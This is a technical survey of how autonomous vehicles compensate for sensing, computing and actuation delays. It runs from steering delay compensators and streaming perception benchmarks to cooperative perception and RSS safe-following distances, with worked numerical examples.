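Goldberg and Butin store each command that has not yet taken effect, along with the time when it should. In each control cycle, a program called the delay compensator starts from the latest measured pose (position and heading) at the time it was captured. It runs the stored commands through a motion model in order, applying each one until the next takes over, to predict the car's pose when the new command will take effect. The controller then calculates the new command as if the car were already in that pose.

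Because the calculation starts at the capture time, it accounts for both the age of the pose and the steering delay. The controller also has to compare the predicted pose with the point planned for the same time. If it compared a pose predicted 0.2 s ahead with the point planned for now, a car at 20 m/s would appear 4 m ahead of the plan.

Steering and braking have different delays, so one version of the compensator predicts two poses, for example one 200 ms ahead for steering and one 300 ms ahead for throttle and brakes. A simpler version uses the steering delay for both.

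The prediction assumes that the car follows its commands exactly. A steady crosswind or a steering system that pulls slightly to one side breaks this assumption in every cycle. Goldberg and Butin therefore add up the errors over time and correct for the constant part separately.

### A steering example

Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m drives at 15 m/s, parallel to the centre line of its lane but 0.26 m to the right of it. The measured pose is 0.1 s old, and the steering responds 0.2 s after each command. The controller sends a command every 0.1 s.

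The motion model is the single-track model, which treats the car as a bicycle. Festl and Stolz (2025), in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, give its equation for the heading:

turning rate = v · tan(δ) / l

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and l the wheelbase. At 15 m/s and 1° of steering, the car turns by 5.4° per second, or about 0.5° in each 0.1 s cycle.

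The controller in this example uses the Stanley method, one of three that Festl and Stolz tested. It measures the distance e from the front axle to the line. At speed v, it steers towards the line by arctan(k·e/v), minus the angle by which the car already points towards it. With k = 1 per second, the first command is arctan(0.26/15), or 1.0° to the left.

When the controller computes the second command, the measured pose has not changed because the first command has not reached the wheels yet. Without compensation, the controller sends 1.0° again, but with compensation, it calculates that the first command will have turned the car by 0.5° and brought the front axle to 0.23 m from the line. The new command is 0.87° − 0.53°, or about 0.3°. The table shows the next steps of the calculation.

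| Command sent at | Steering without compensation | Predicted heading | Steering with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0° left | 0° | 1.0° left |
| 0.1 s | 1.0° left | 0.5° left | 0.3° left |
| 0.2 s | 1.0° left | 0.7° left | 0.1° left |
| 0.3 s | 1.0° left | 0.7° left | 0.1° right |

The uncompensated controller sends the full correction four times before it can measure the effect of the first. The car turns too far and crosses to the left of the line after about 0.9 s. The correction back is also late and too strong, and after 1.7 s the car is 0.32 m to the right of the line, farther away than at the start. With compensation, the car is 0.07 m from the line at that time and still approaching it smoothly.

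In this example, the motion model is perfect and the delay is known exactly, so the compensated car follows the path it would follow without any delay, but 0.3 s later. Festl and Stolz also show that at constant speed, the effect depends only on the sum of the two delays. A pose that is 0.3 s old with instant steering would cause the same oscillation.

A simpler way to stop the oscillation is to make the controller gentler. A smaller k makes it respond less to the distance from the line, and some other controllers can aim at a point farther ahead. Festl and Stolz found that this makes a controller less sensitive to delay, but the car takes longer to reach its path. Compensation avoids that slowdown as long as the model and the delay value are accurate. Some neural networks instead learn to output the steering for a later moment directly.

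### Lag and dead time in Autoware's controller

In the example, the steering does nothing for 0.2 s, a delay engineers call dead time, and then jumps to the new angle. Real steering also has lag, meaning it takes time to reach the new angle once it starts to move.

Autoware's controller includes steering lag in its motion model. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which simulates the car's path under different series of steering commands and picks the series with the lowest weighted sum of errors and steering effort. Autoware Foundation's *MPC Lateral Controller*, an older version of the documentation, gives a forecast of 70 steps of 0.1 s, or 7 s. The default steering time constant is 0.3 s, so in the model the wheels complete 28% of a change in angle after 0.1 s, 63% after 0.3 s and 86% after 0.6 s. Because the forecast accounts for this lag, the controller can begin to turn the wheel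 before a bend.

That documentation describes the time constant as the approximate delay from the commanded to the actual steering angle and lists no separate setting for dead time. During a slow, steady turn of the wheel, a lag of 0.3 s and a dead time of 0.3 s have nearly the same effect, because both leave the wheels 0.3 s behind. But 0.1 s after a sudden command, the lag model predicts more than a quarter of the movement, when steering with dead time has not moved at all.

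An earlier version of the controller did treat dead time separately. *mpc_follower*, a change proposed on GitLab to Autoware's older code, makes the controller save its previous commands and advance the motion model through them before calculating the next one. This is essentially the method in Uber's patent. The developer added this compensation because delays in the sensors and in the link between the computer and the vehicle caused oscillation or poor tracking.

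The controller also adds delay because it smooths its steering output with a low-pass filter, which removes changes above about 3 Hz. A simple filter with this limit delays slow steering movements by roughly 50 to 75 ms, depending on its design. Raising the limit would shorten the delay but let more noise through to the steering.

Autoware's default values suit a Lexus RX 450h at speeds below 40 km/h. For other vehicles, the documentation advises developers to set the steering time constant first and then raise the weight on the sideways error until the car begins to oscillate. If the time constant is wrong, the car will probably oscillate at a lower weight, and developers will have to settle for a gentler controller.

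### What a wrong delay value does

A compensator needs the right delay to identify which commands are still pending. If the assumed delay is too short, it leaves out the oldest pending commands, as though the measured pose already included them. The controller then repeats part of a correction, as it did in the example. If the assumed delay is too long, the compensator counts some commands twice, once in the measured pose and once in the prediction. It then predicts a position too far into the turn, so the controller straightens the wheel too early.

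Festl and Stolz tested this in simulation. At walking pace, a dead time of 0.4 s made all three of their controllers oscillate around a straight path. They then simulated a car with realistic tyres driving at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) through a right-hand bend with a radius of 27 m, followed by a left-hand bend that gradually opened out. The car had a dead time of 0.27 s, which together with the steering lag gave a total delay of about 0.4 s.

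With the compensator set to 0.4 s, all three controllers followed the path far better than without compensation and better than with a setting of 0.2 s, though not as well as with no delay. In the tight bend, the car turns at about 24° per second, so a setting 0.2 s too short puts the predicted heading almost 5° off and the predicted position 2.2 m too far back.

The compensator was less sensitive to errors in the car's dimensions. When Festl and Stolz set the wheelbase 10% too short, the tracking error rose only slightly, but the steering angle began to oscillate at higher speeds. Passengers would notice this even if the car stayed in its lane.

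The true delay can also change while the car is driving, because of the data links, the software and the steering motor. Goldberg and Butin propose measuring it continuously. Their software calculates the time shift between the steering commands and feedback from the steering column, such as its position or torque. The method needs some steering movement, because both signals are almost flat on a long straight road.

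### Computing time that changes from cycle to cycle

A controller that solves an optimization problem in every cycle, such as MPC, takes longer in some situations than in others. In *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2021) therefore estimate the computing time anew in each cycle. They argue that always planning for the longest time makes the car slow to react.

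While their system calculates new commands, a fast low-level program executes buffered commands from the previous calculation. At the start of each cycle, the system uses a Kalman filter to predict from earlier cycles how long the calculation will take, and adds a margin. It then uses the buffered commands to predict the car's state after that time plus the actuators' fixed delay, and starts the new calculation from this state. If the calculation finishes early, the system holds the new commands until they are due. The method resembles Apollo's stitching, but with an adjustable lead instead of a fixed 0.1 s.

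The margin matters because the vehicle will already have passed the starting point of a plan that arrives late. The planner in *Latency accommodation in trajectory generation* can use an average of recent delays. An average suits a forecast of where a pedestrian will be, since it is about equally likely to be too long or too short. If it were used to set the start of a plan, the plan would arrive late about half the time.

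Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2022), in *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing*, set the margin to twice the predicted variance, but they probably mean twice the standard deviation. If computing times average 100 ms with a standard deviation of 20 ms, a margin of two standard deviations gives a limit of 140 ms. Twice the variance, calculated in seconds, would add less than 1 ms to the average. Even with the larger margin, about one calculation in 44 would be late if the times followed a normal distribution. At ten calculations a second, one would be late every four or five seconds, so the buffer must hold enough old commands to use until the new ones arrive.

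In the 2021 study, the researchers simulated a car that was overtaking when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked. The car clipped the other vehicle when it had no delay compensation. It also hit the vehicle with a constant allowance of 0.2 s, because the controller reacted too slowly to the changing path. With the variable estimate, the car passed safely. In another test, the uncompensated car swung too wide around a stationary obstacle and hit it on the way back. A long constant allowance prevented the collision but still left a large overshoot, which the variable estimate reduced.

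The overtaking test shows that compensating for too much delay can be as harmful as ignoring it. Kalaria and colleagues also conclude that a constant upper limit is ineffective in rapidly changing surroundings, but one scenario can't prove this. The result depends on how far the limit exceeds the usual computing time, and a tighter constant might have avoided the crash.

The 2022 study added simulated racing at up to 180 km/h. The table gives lap times and how many times the car crossed the edge of the track.

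| Controller | Compensation | Lap time | Edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | off | 35.46 s | 1 |
| MPC | on | 35.34 s | 0 |
| Neural network with safety controller | off | 38.04 s | 2 |
| Neural network with safety controller | on | 36.51 s | 0 |

The neural network had learned to drive in conditions without delay, so the researchers compensated for the delay outside the network. They gave it the predicted state as input and adjusted its commands for the steering lag. The method is therefore useful for controllers that developers cannot easily retrain.

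The lap times come from single runs, and the 0.12 s difference for the MPC controller is too small to be meaningful. The edge crossings are more informative, because a car at the limit of its grip has no spare grip to correct for a late command. In the 2021 study, a similar network lost control of the car in a bend at 75 m/s, although its computing time averaged only 0.02 s, during which the car travels 1.5 m.

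The simulated steering also responded much faster than Autoware's default. In the 2021 study, Kalaria and colleagues measured a time constant of about 0.03 s for the simulated Toyota Prius, compared with 0.3 s for Autoware's Lexus. On a real car with slower steering, the steering lag could matter more than the computing time, and an error in the steering model would then do more harm than an error in the predicted computing time.

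## Neural networks trained to forecast past their own delay

The trackers and controllers described so far compensate for the delay with motion models chosen by engineers, such as a constant speed or turning rate. A neural network can instead learn from recorded traffic how a scene usually changes during the delay, and output the positions or steering angle for a later moment. Comparing the two approaches requires a test that penalizes delay. Ordinary tests of object detectors do not, because they compare each result with the frame the detector processed, however long processing took.

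### Scoring results against the present

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, introduced such a test and called its result streaming accuracy. The video keeps running while the detector works. Each time a new frame arrives, the test compares the objects' true positions in that frame with the latest result available:

result scored at time t = the output with the latest finishing time before t

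If the detector is still busy, its previous result counts again.

Suppose a car in the image is 100 pixels wide and moves sideways at 200 pixels per second. A slow detector draws a perfect box around it, but the result is 0.3 s old when the test scores it, so the box is 60 pixels behind the car. A fast detector's result is only 0.05 s old, which puts its box 10 pixels behind, and a detection error adds 10 pixels in the same direction. The test divides the area the box and the car share by the total area they cover. This gives 40/160 = 0.25 for the slow detector and 80/120 = 0.67 for the fast one. With a typical minimum of 0.5, the fast detector's box counts as correct. The slow detector's box counts as two errors, a missed car and a false detection where the car used to be.

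Li and colleagues tested existing detectors on city driving videos at 30 frames a second. They measured running time from when the image was in the computer's memory to when the result was there, which excludes camera exposure and image transfer. The table shows average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections.

| Configuration | Running time | Average precision |
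|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | not counted | 38.0 |
| Accurate detector | 701 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector, better scheduling | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same with a Kalman forecaster | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same with larger images | 93 ms | 17.8 |
| The same with unlimited graphics processors (simulated) | 93 ms | 20.3 |

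The accurate detector lost more than 80% of its score and ended up barely ahead of the fastest one. On objects large in the image, it scored much lower than the fastest one, 9.3 against 18.1. The medium detector's overall score was about twice that of either.

The forecaster is a Kalman filter that tracks the position and size of each box and how quickly they change. It predicts these values for every new frame but corrects its estimates only when the detector finishes. The filter takes less than 2 ms on an ordinary processor and added 3.7 points. It also changed which detector was best, because larger images were worth the extra 36 ms once the forecaster made up for part of the delay.

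Extra graphics processors helped less. They let the computer start work on every frame, but each result still took 93 ms. *Chanakya* (2021), which describes a scheduler that learns from experience, also finds that extra processors produce more results but don't make any of them arrive sooner.

### When waiting gives fresher results

Scheduling improved results by sometimes leaving the processor idle. At 30 frames a second, the medium detector takes 57 ms, or 1.7 frame intervals. If it starts on frame 0, it finishes at 1.7 intervals, when the newest frame is frame 1. That frame is already 0.7 intervals old, and processing it immediately would produce a result at 3.4. If the detector waits for frame 2, it finishes at 3.7, only slightly later and with a newer frame.

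The table shows how many frames behind the latest result is each time the test scores it, assuming that the running time is constant.

| Frame scored | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always busy | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Waits for a fresh frame | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Waiting reduces the average data age from 100 to 83 ms. Both are well above the 57 ms running time because each result stays in use until the next one replaces it.

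The scheduler compares how far into a frame interval it is now (say, 0.7) with how far into one the next calculation would end if it started immediately (say, 0.4). If the second number is smaller, it waits. Li and colleagues show that for a constant running time of more than one frame interval, this is at least as good as never waiting, over a long enough video. In practice the running time varies, and the rule can lower the score when the running time is close to one frame interval. For a detector that took 34 ms, the score fell from 6.5 to 6.3.

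Detectors that finish within one frame interval do not need this scheduling. Their results are always scored against the next frame, so *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) trains the network to output the next frame's boxes directly.

### From image boxes to positions on the road

A planner needs to know where objects are on the road, and calculating this from camera images is slow. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found in *Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception?* that most detectors that do this need more than 300 ms even on a powerful graphics card. Their 2023 benchmark, ASAP, measures the streaming accuracy of detectors that use six cameras. It uses recorded drives from the public nuScenes collection, which has labels for only two frames a second, so they filled in labels for 12 frames a second, mostly by interpolation.

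The delay changed which detector came first. In the ordinary test, the detector BEVFormer scored 0.415 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of BEVDepth with 0.348. In the streaming test on an RTX 3090 card, BEVFormer scored 0.310, behind BEVDepth with 0.323. BEVDepth runs 3.6 times as fast. Giving it a larger network and larger images raised its ordinary score to 0.412 but lowered its streaming score to 0.311.

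Wang and colleagues then added two kinds of forecast to BEVDepth. One moves each object at its estimated velocity until the moment of scoring. The other is a version of the network trained to output the objects' positions in the next frame. The table compares both with keeping the last result unchanged. Its last row comes from *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, in which Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their own detector on an embedded computer.

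| Computer | Results per second | Last result held | Constant velocity | Learned, fixed time | Learned, actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 8.6 | 0.323 | 0.328 | 0.329 | – |
| RTX 2070S | 4.4 | 0.306 | 0.316 | 0.313 | – |
| GTX 1060 | 1.4 | 0.226 | 0.263 | 0.235 | – |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 1.8 | 0.304 | 0.331 | 0.314 | 0.353 |

Assuming constant velocity improved the score by about 2%, 3% and 16% on the three graphics cards. The learned forecast did equally well on the fastest card but gained only 4% on the slowest, the GTX 1060. The learned forecast always predicts one frame (83 ms) ahead, while the constant-velocity formula can predict over any length of time, including the roughly 0.7 s the GTX 1060 needs for each result.

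The gain from assuming constant velocity depends on the type of object and the accuracy of the speed estimates. With BEVFormer on the RTX 3090, the assumption raised the score by 28% for cars and 37% for buses, but only 5% for pedestrians, who move little during the delay. The total gain was 11% with BEVFormer, whose speed estimates were typically off by 0.4 m/s, and 5% with a detector whose estimates were typically off by 1.3 m/s.

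### Forecasting for the actual delay

Peng and colleagues' detector, LASP, adapts to the delay in two places, the first of which is its memory of earlier frames. Detectors usually learn to combine frames spaced at a fixed interval, and they become less accurate when that interval changes. LASP moves each remembered object by its velocity times the actual interval. It also updates the network's internal description of the object for the same interval, using a differential equation whose coefficients it learned in training.

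The second is the output, which contains a predicted path for each object instead of a single position. When the calculation finishes, the software picks the point on each path that matches the time it took. It then keeps moving the objects along their paths until the next result arrives. This matters on the Orin, where a result is about 0.56 s old when it arrives and about 1.1 s old just before the next one replaces it. A learned forecast for the moment of arrival is out of date for most of that period, which probably explains why it did worse than constant velocity.

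LASP's streaming score of 0.353 is about 80% of its score in the ordinary test, compared with about 75% for constant velocity and about 69% for holding the last result. Constant velocity therefore provides more than half of the improvement over holding the last result, and the learned paths provide the rest. Peng and colleagues attribute the learned paths' advantage to interactions between objects and to movements that are not in a straight line.

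Optimized software nearly doubled the detector's rate, to 3.4 results a second, and gave a score of 0.334, almost the same as constant-velocity prediction at the lower rate. Developers could combine faster software with predicted paths, but the reported results do not include that combination.

A car's computer runs many other programs at the same time. When Wang and colleagues had the RTX 3090 run ten small image-classification tasks alongside BEVFormer, BEVFormer's streaming score fell by 38%. Constant-velocity prediction raised the reduced score by only 8%.

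### Predicting the steering instead of the scene

For lane keeping, a network can forecast the steering angle directly, without forecasting the motion of objects. Khalil and Kwon's PLM-Net starts with an existing network that calculates a steering angle from a camera image and the car's speed. A second network uses the first one's output and internal features to predict the right angle for 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 s later. It learned from recordings that matched each image with a human driver's steering at those later times. Such predictions are possible because the camera already shows the bend the car is about to enter.

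While driving, the software measures the delay and interpolates between the two nearest predictions. If the delay is 0.22 s and the predicted steering angles are 2° for 0.20 s and 3° for 0.25 s, the car steers by 2.4°. Unlike the compensator in Uber's patent, this method doesn't need a model of the vehicle, and the original network stays unchanged. The extra calculation takes 3.6 ms per image.

Khalil and Kwon tested PLM-Net in a simulator at about 60 km/h. With a constant delay of 0.2 s, the steering wheel was on average 86° away from its position in a run without delay. PLM-Net reduced this difference by 62%, to 33°. With a delay that varied between 0 and 0.35 s, it reduced the difference by 79%, from 150° to 32°.

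Most measures of the car's path also improved, but one got worse. With the constant delay, the area between the car's path and the lane centre over the whole track rose from 23,045 to 39,523 when PLM-Net was on. The paper's text nevertheless lists this measure among the improvements. The area shrank on each of the three sections examined separately, so the whole-track figure may be an artefact of the measure.

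The test was also easier than real driving because the simulated road had no other traffic, the speed was fixed, and the software received the exact delay. In a real car, a sensor driver that timestamps its images 60 ms late would make PLM-Net output the steering command for a moment 60 ms too early. The test excluded delays above 0.35 s because the original network left the track at about that delay.

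### Delayed data from other vehicles

Cars can also exchange data by radio with other vehicles or roadside sensors, which may detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Many experimental systems send feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network calculates from sensor data before it identifies any objects. The radio link adds delay, so the receiving car has to combine an old map from the sender with a new one of its own.

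*Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception* (Lei, Ren and colleagues, 2022) showed that when vehicles share perception data without compensating for delay, the results can be worse than if they shared nothing. In simulated traffic, the system missed cars or put them in the wrong place when the received data were about a second old. Each cell of its grid is 2 m wide, so a car at 10 m/s moves five cells in one second.

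The compensation module, SyncNet, takes the last three maps from a sender and estimates the next one, then repeats this step until it reaches the present. It also estimates a weight for each part of the map, so that it can rely less on areas where the forecast is poor. Finally, it blends the forecast with the latest map it received, in proportions that depend on the delay, because at short delays the forecast can introduce larger errors than the delay itself.

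SyncNet improved detection by up to 15.6%, and sharing data between vehicles still gave better detection than using one vehicle's data alone at delays of up to ten frames, or 2 s. These results come from simulated lidar data in which an average of fewer than three vehicles per scene shared data.

Later research used recordings from real junctions. *BEVSync*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, combined a car's camera with roadside cameras. The table shows detection scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two transmission delays. The car's own camera scored 15.8.

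| Method | 100 ms | 300 ms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features, no compensation | 25.7 | 19.1 | 26% |
| Shared object lists, Kalman filter | 20.6 | 18.7 | 10% |
| Shared features, BEVSync | 31.6 | 28.3 | 10% |

BEVSync had the highest scores, but when the delay grew, it lost at least as large a share of its score as the Kalman filter did. Much of its lead over the filter therefore probably comes from sharing features, which contain more information than finished object lists, rather than from better forecasting. Clock errors had little effect on BEVSync, whose score at the longer delay fell by less than 0.1 when the two clocks disagreed by a random amount of up to 50 ms.

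In *Latency Robust Cooperative Perception using Asynchronous Feature Fusion*, Wang and Nordström (2025) describe another approach, LRCP, which uses predicted motion to combine old features directly with new ones. They again use data from real junctions and a scale from 0 to 100, and they group their results by object speed.

| Object speed | No delay | 100 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
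| Up to 5 m/s | 67.6 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| 5 to 10 m/s | 80.5 | 79.5 | 76.3 | 71.6 |
| 10 m/s or more | 79.1 | 76.4 | 67.9 | 58.2 |

Half a second of delay barely affected LRCP's score for slow objects but cut its score for fast ones by more than a quarter. LRCP still helped a great deal with fast objects at 300 ms, where the score without compensation was 35.7. But at 500 ms the uncompensated score was 54.0, only about four points below LRCP's. A longer delay should not make detection easier, so the figures for fast objects may come from a small sample.

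Some newer methods follow individual objects more closely. *TraF-Align* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses past observations to predict the path of each object's features up to the receiving car's current time.

### Driving models that reason before acting

Some driving models write out their reasoning before they plan a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from NVIDIA that states which road users or conditions affect its decision, and a separate decoder then produces the trajectory. The explanation is meant to help in rare situations, but the model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer explanations take more time.

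*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the model's reasoning step as the main bottleneck, followed by the trajectory decoder. Dinh (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, reduced reasoning time to about a quarter. Most of the reasoning text is routine and follows from the car's recent path, so a faster component can generate it, while the original model handles the parts that depend on new visual evidence. The total delay falls by a smaller proportion. If reasoning took 0.8 s of a 1 s total, for example, the total would fall to 0.4 s.

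Other designs let the car act while a large model is still reasoning. The older LMDrive model runs only in every second control cycle and repeats its last command in between. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) adds a small action network to LMDrive. This network calculates a new command in every cycle, using stored intermediate results that the large model updates less often.

*AutoMoT* (2026) uses a similar division, with the reasoning part running 1.0 s behind the action part. Reusing the stored results cut the calculation time from 143 to 63 ms, with only a minor effect on planning quality. At 20 m/s, the car travels 1.6 m less during the shorter calculation, but it still travels 20 m during the 1.0 s reasoning lag. If a pedestrian steps into the road during that second, the action part has to respond without any reasoning about the pedestrian.

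*Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026), a study of robot navigation, criticizes such designs because the fast planner acts on old guidance until the slow reasoner has finished. Its model sends the planner new guidance with every token, so the planner receives part of the reasoning early, but that reasoning can still be based on old camera images.

None of these changes moves the scene forward in time. *VLASH* (2025), also for robots, moves only the robot's own position forward. It predicts that position from the robot's pending commands, as the delay compensator in Uber's patent does, and gives it to the network along with the current image. It does not correct for other road users' movement, because their future commands are unknown.

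### What an average score leaves out

Average scores are a poor measure of how well a detector forecasts when it matters most. Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, and 20 of them are cars that have just braked hard or pedestrians who have just stepped off the kerb. A detector that gets all 20 wrong has missed only 0.2% of the objects in the test, and could still outscore another detector by doing slightly better on cars in steady traffic.

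Some dangerous errors can still count as correct detections in the nuScenes score, which averages over four limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) on the distance between an object's detected and true centres. In the earlier example of a car ahead that brakes hard, a constant-velocity forecast over 0.5 s is 0.75 m off, so the detection passes three of the four limits even though the forecast speed is 3 m/s too high.

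A separate speed score can also be misleading. The usual method measures speed errors only for objects that the detector placed correctly. In a streaming test, fast objects are often too far from their forecast positions to count, which leaves mostly slow and parked ones. Wang and colleagues found that this made the speed error look smaller with delay than without, so they measure it in the ordinary test instead.

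*Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) shows that the balance between speed and accuracy depends strongly on the scene, and that the configuration with the best average performance is not the best in every scene. Its method therefore adjusts the configuration while the system is running.

A learned forecast could handle sudden manoeuvres better than a constant-velocity forecast, because the image may contain early signs such as brake lights or a pedestrian turning towards the road. The average scores do not show whether the networks use these signs. A better test would separately score objects that changed speed or direction during the delay. Wang and Nordström's breakdown by speed does not do this, since a car at a steady 15 m/s is easier to forecast than one at 8 m/s that has just begun to brake.

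## How much distance the remaining delay requires

A self-driving car cannot reliably forecast that a driver will brake just after its sensor's last capture, so it has to keep enough distance to stop even when its forecast is wrong. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance technology, proposed a formula for this distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules, the simplest of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

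### The safe following distance

The rule assumes a bad but plausible case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond and may even accelerate during that time, and then it brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch by the time both have stopped:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b_r. The front car brakes by at most b_f. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

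The table gives the required distance for two cars at 20 m/s, if the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² before braking at 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Response time 0.5 s | Response time 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the initial speed during the response time | 10.0 m | 20.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m | 1.0 m |
| Braking distance of the rear car | 36.75 m | 40.3 m |
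| Braking distance of the front car (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe distance | 22.0 m | 36.3 m |

The extra half second adds 14.3 m to the required distance, although a car at 20 m/s covers only 10 m in that time. The other 4.3 m come from the assumed acceleration, because the car travels farther while it speeds up and then has to brake from 22 m/s instead of 21 m/s. Even with no delay, the formula requires 8.3 m because it assumes the front car brakes harder than the one behind.

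If the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within the response time, at a rate of at least b_r, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. This is because the rear car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the proof with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step. The result still depends on the numbers that developers put into the formula.

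### Why the response time starts at capture

The number most relevant to perception delay is ρ. It has to cover that delay as well as planning and braking, even if the planner extrapolates the front car to the present, because the front car may brake just after the capture and the extrapolation would miss it.

Suppose the sensor captures the front car at position x and speed v, and the driver brakes at rate b immediately afterwards. The car stops at

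x + v²/(2b)

The planner receives the data after a perception delay τ. It extrapolates the car to x + v·τ and, to be careful, assumes that the car starts to brake hard right now. It therefore expects the car to stop at

x + v·τ + v²/(2b)

If a car starts braking at the beginning of the delay and the planner assumes it kept its speed, the planner places its stopping point too far ahead by v·τ, or 10 m at 20 m/s and a delay of 0.5 s. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the error in its present position accounts for only 1 m of this. The other 9 m come from the error in its speed. The planner calculates a stopping distance of 25 m from 20 m/s, but the car has already slowed to 16 m/s and needs only 16 m to stop.

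Suppose perception takes 0.5 s, and planning and brake response together take another 0.5 s. A planner that ignores the perception delay accepts a gap of 22.0 m. If the front car brakes just after the sensor capture and the rear car holds its speed for the full second before braking, the rear car hits the front car at about 31 km/h.

Because extrapolation cannot reveal this braking, the planner has to count the response time from the capture. In the example, the response time is then 1 s and the safe distance is 36.3 m. If the planner's own car is known to have held its speed during the perception delay, the planner can leave out the assumed acceleration for that half second, and 32.0 m is enough. This is 10 m more than the distance the planner accepted, and the difference equals the error in the stopping point.

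The wait for the next frame also adds to the response time. In the earlier example of ten results a second, each 0.5 s old, this wait brings the perception part to 0.6 s. If the brakes need another 0.3 s, the response time is 0.9 s and the safe distance is 33.4 m.

The tracker may also need more than one frame to detect the braking. After 0.1 s of braking at 8 m/s², the front car is only 4 cm behind where it would be at constant speed. After 0.3 s the difference is 36 cm, about the typical measurement error in the earlier tracking examples. If the tracker takes 0.3 s to detect the braking, the response time rises to 1.1 s and the safe distance to 39.3 m. Radar can shorten this step because it measures the closing speed directly.

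### Objections to the formula

The most common objection to worst-case assumptions is that they make the car drive too cautiously, a problem Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge. If the rear car assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the distance in the example would rise from 22.0 to 47 m at a response time of 0.5 s. Longer gaps also reduce the capacity of the road, so a shorter delay helps traffic flow as well as safety. If cars are 5 m long and drive at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 2,670 cars an hour with gaps of 22.0 m, but only 1,740 with gaps of 36.3 m.

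The required response can also be harsh. In the basic single-lane version, a car whose gap is one metre too short has to brake at 6 m/s² after the response time, even if the car ahead is not braking. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up to the RSS proposal, replies that the model should allow agile driving. It adapts RSS to driver assistance with a different braking profile that lets a car brake preventively and keep the mathematical guarantee. But gentler braking needs more room. If the rear car in the example brakes at 4 instead of 6 m/s², the safe distance for a response time of 0.5 s rises to 40.4 m.

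Another objection is that the guarantee depends on parameters that someone has to choose. Developers cannot know in advance how well the front car's brakes work. If they assume 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops 5 m earlier than expected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. Recordings of human driving can help, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a study that used them to calibrate the parameters. Such recordings show how drivers usually behave, but regulators still have to decide which rare cases the car should be able to handle.

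The most important objection to using the formula with delayed data is that it assumes the measured distance and speeds are correct. In the example, if the tracker overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the calculated safe distance is 2.6 m too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit the driving rules to what they call nominal safety, which means making the right decisions when hardware and software work without errors.

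"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" treats sensing errors separately, through a statistical model and redundant sensors. At least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object. The target is one fatality per billion hours of driving, and about 100,000 hours of recorded data should be enough to support it. If each of two independent subsystems makes a dangerous mistake in 3 out of 100,000 hours, both do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

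Redundancy works only if the two subsystems make independent mistakes, and fog or a wrong clock could affect both at once. It also does not shorten the delay. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites later work that builds perception uncertainty into the model. A simple way to do this would be to assume the lowest plausible speed for the front car and the shortest plausible gap.

### Response times in UN Regulation 157

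*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It requires these systems to avoid every reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. Several of its rules limit their response time, directly or indirectly.

The regulation sets a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h. For cars, this gap rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. National rules apply above 60 km/h. The system also has to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap.

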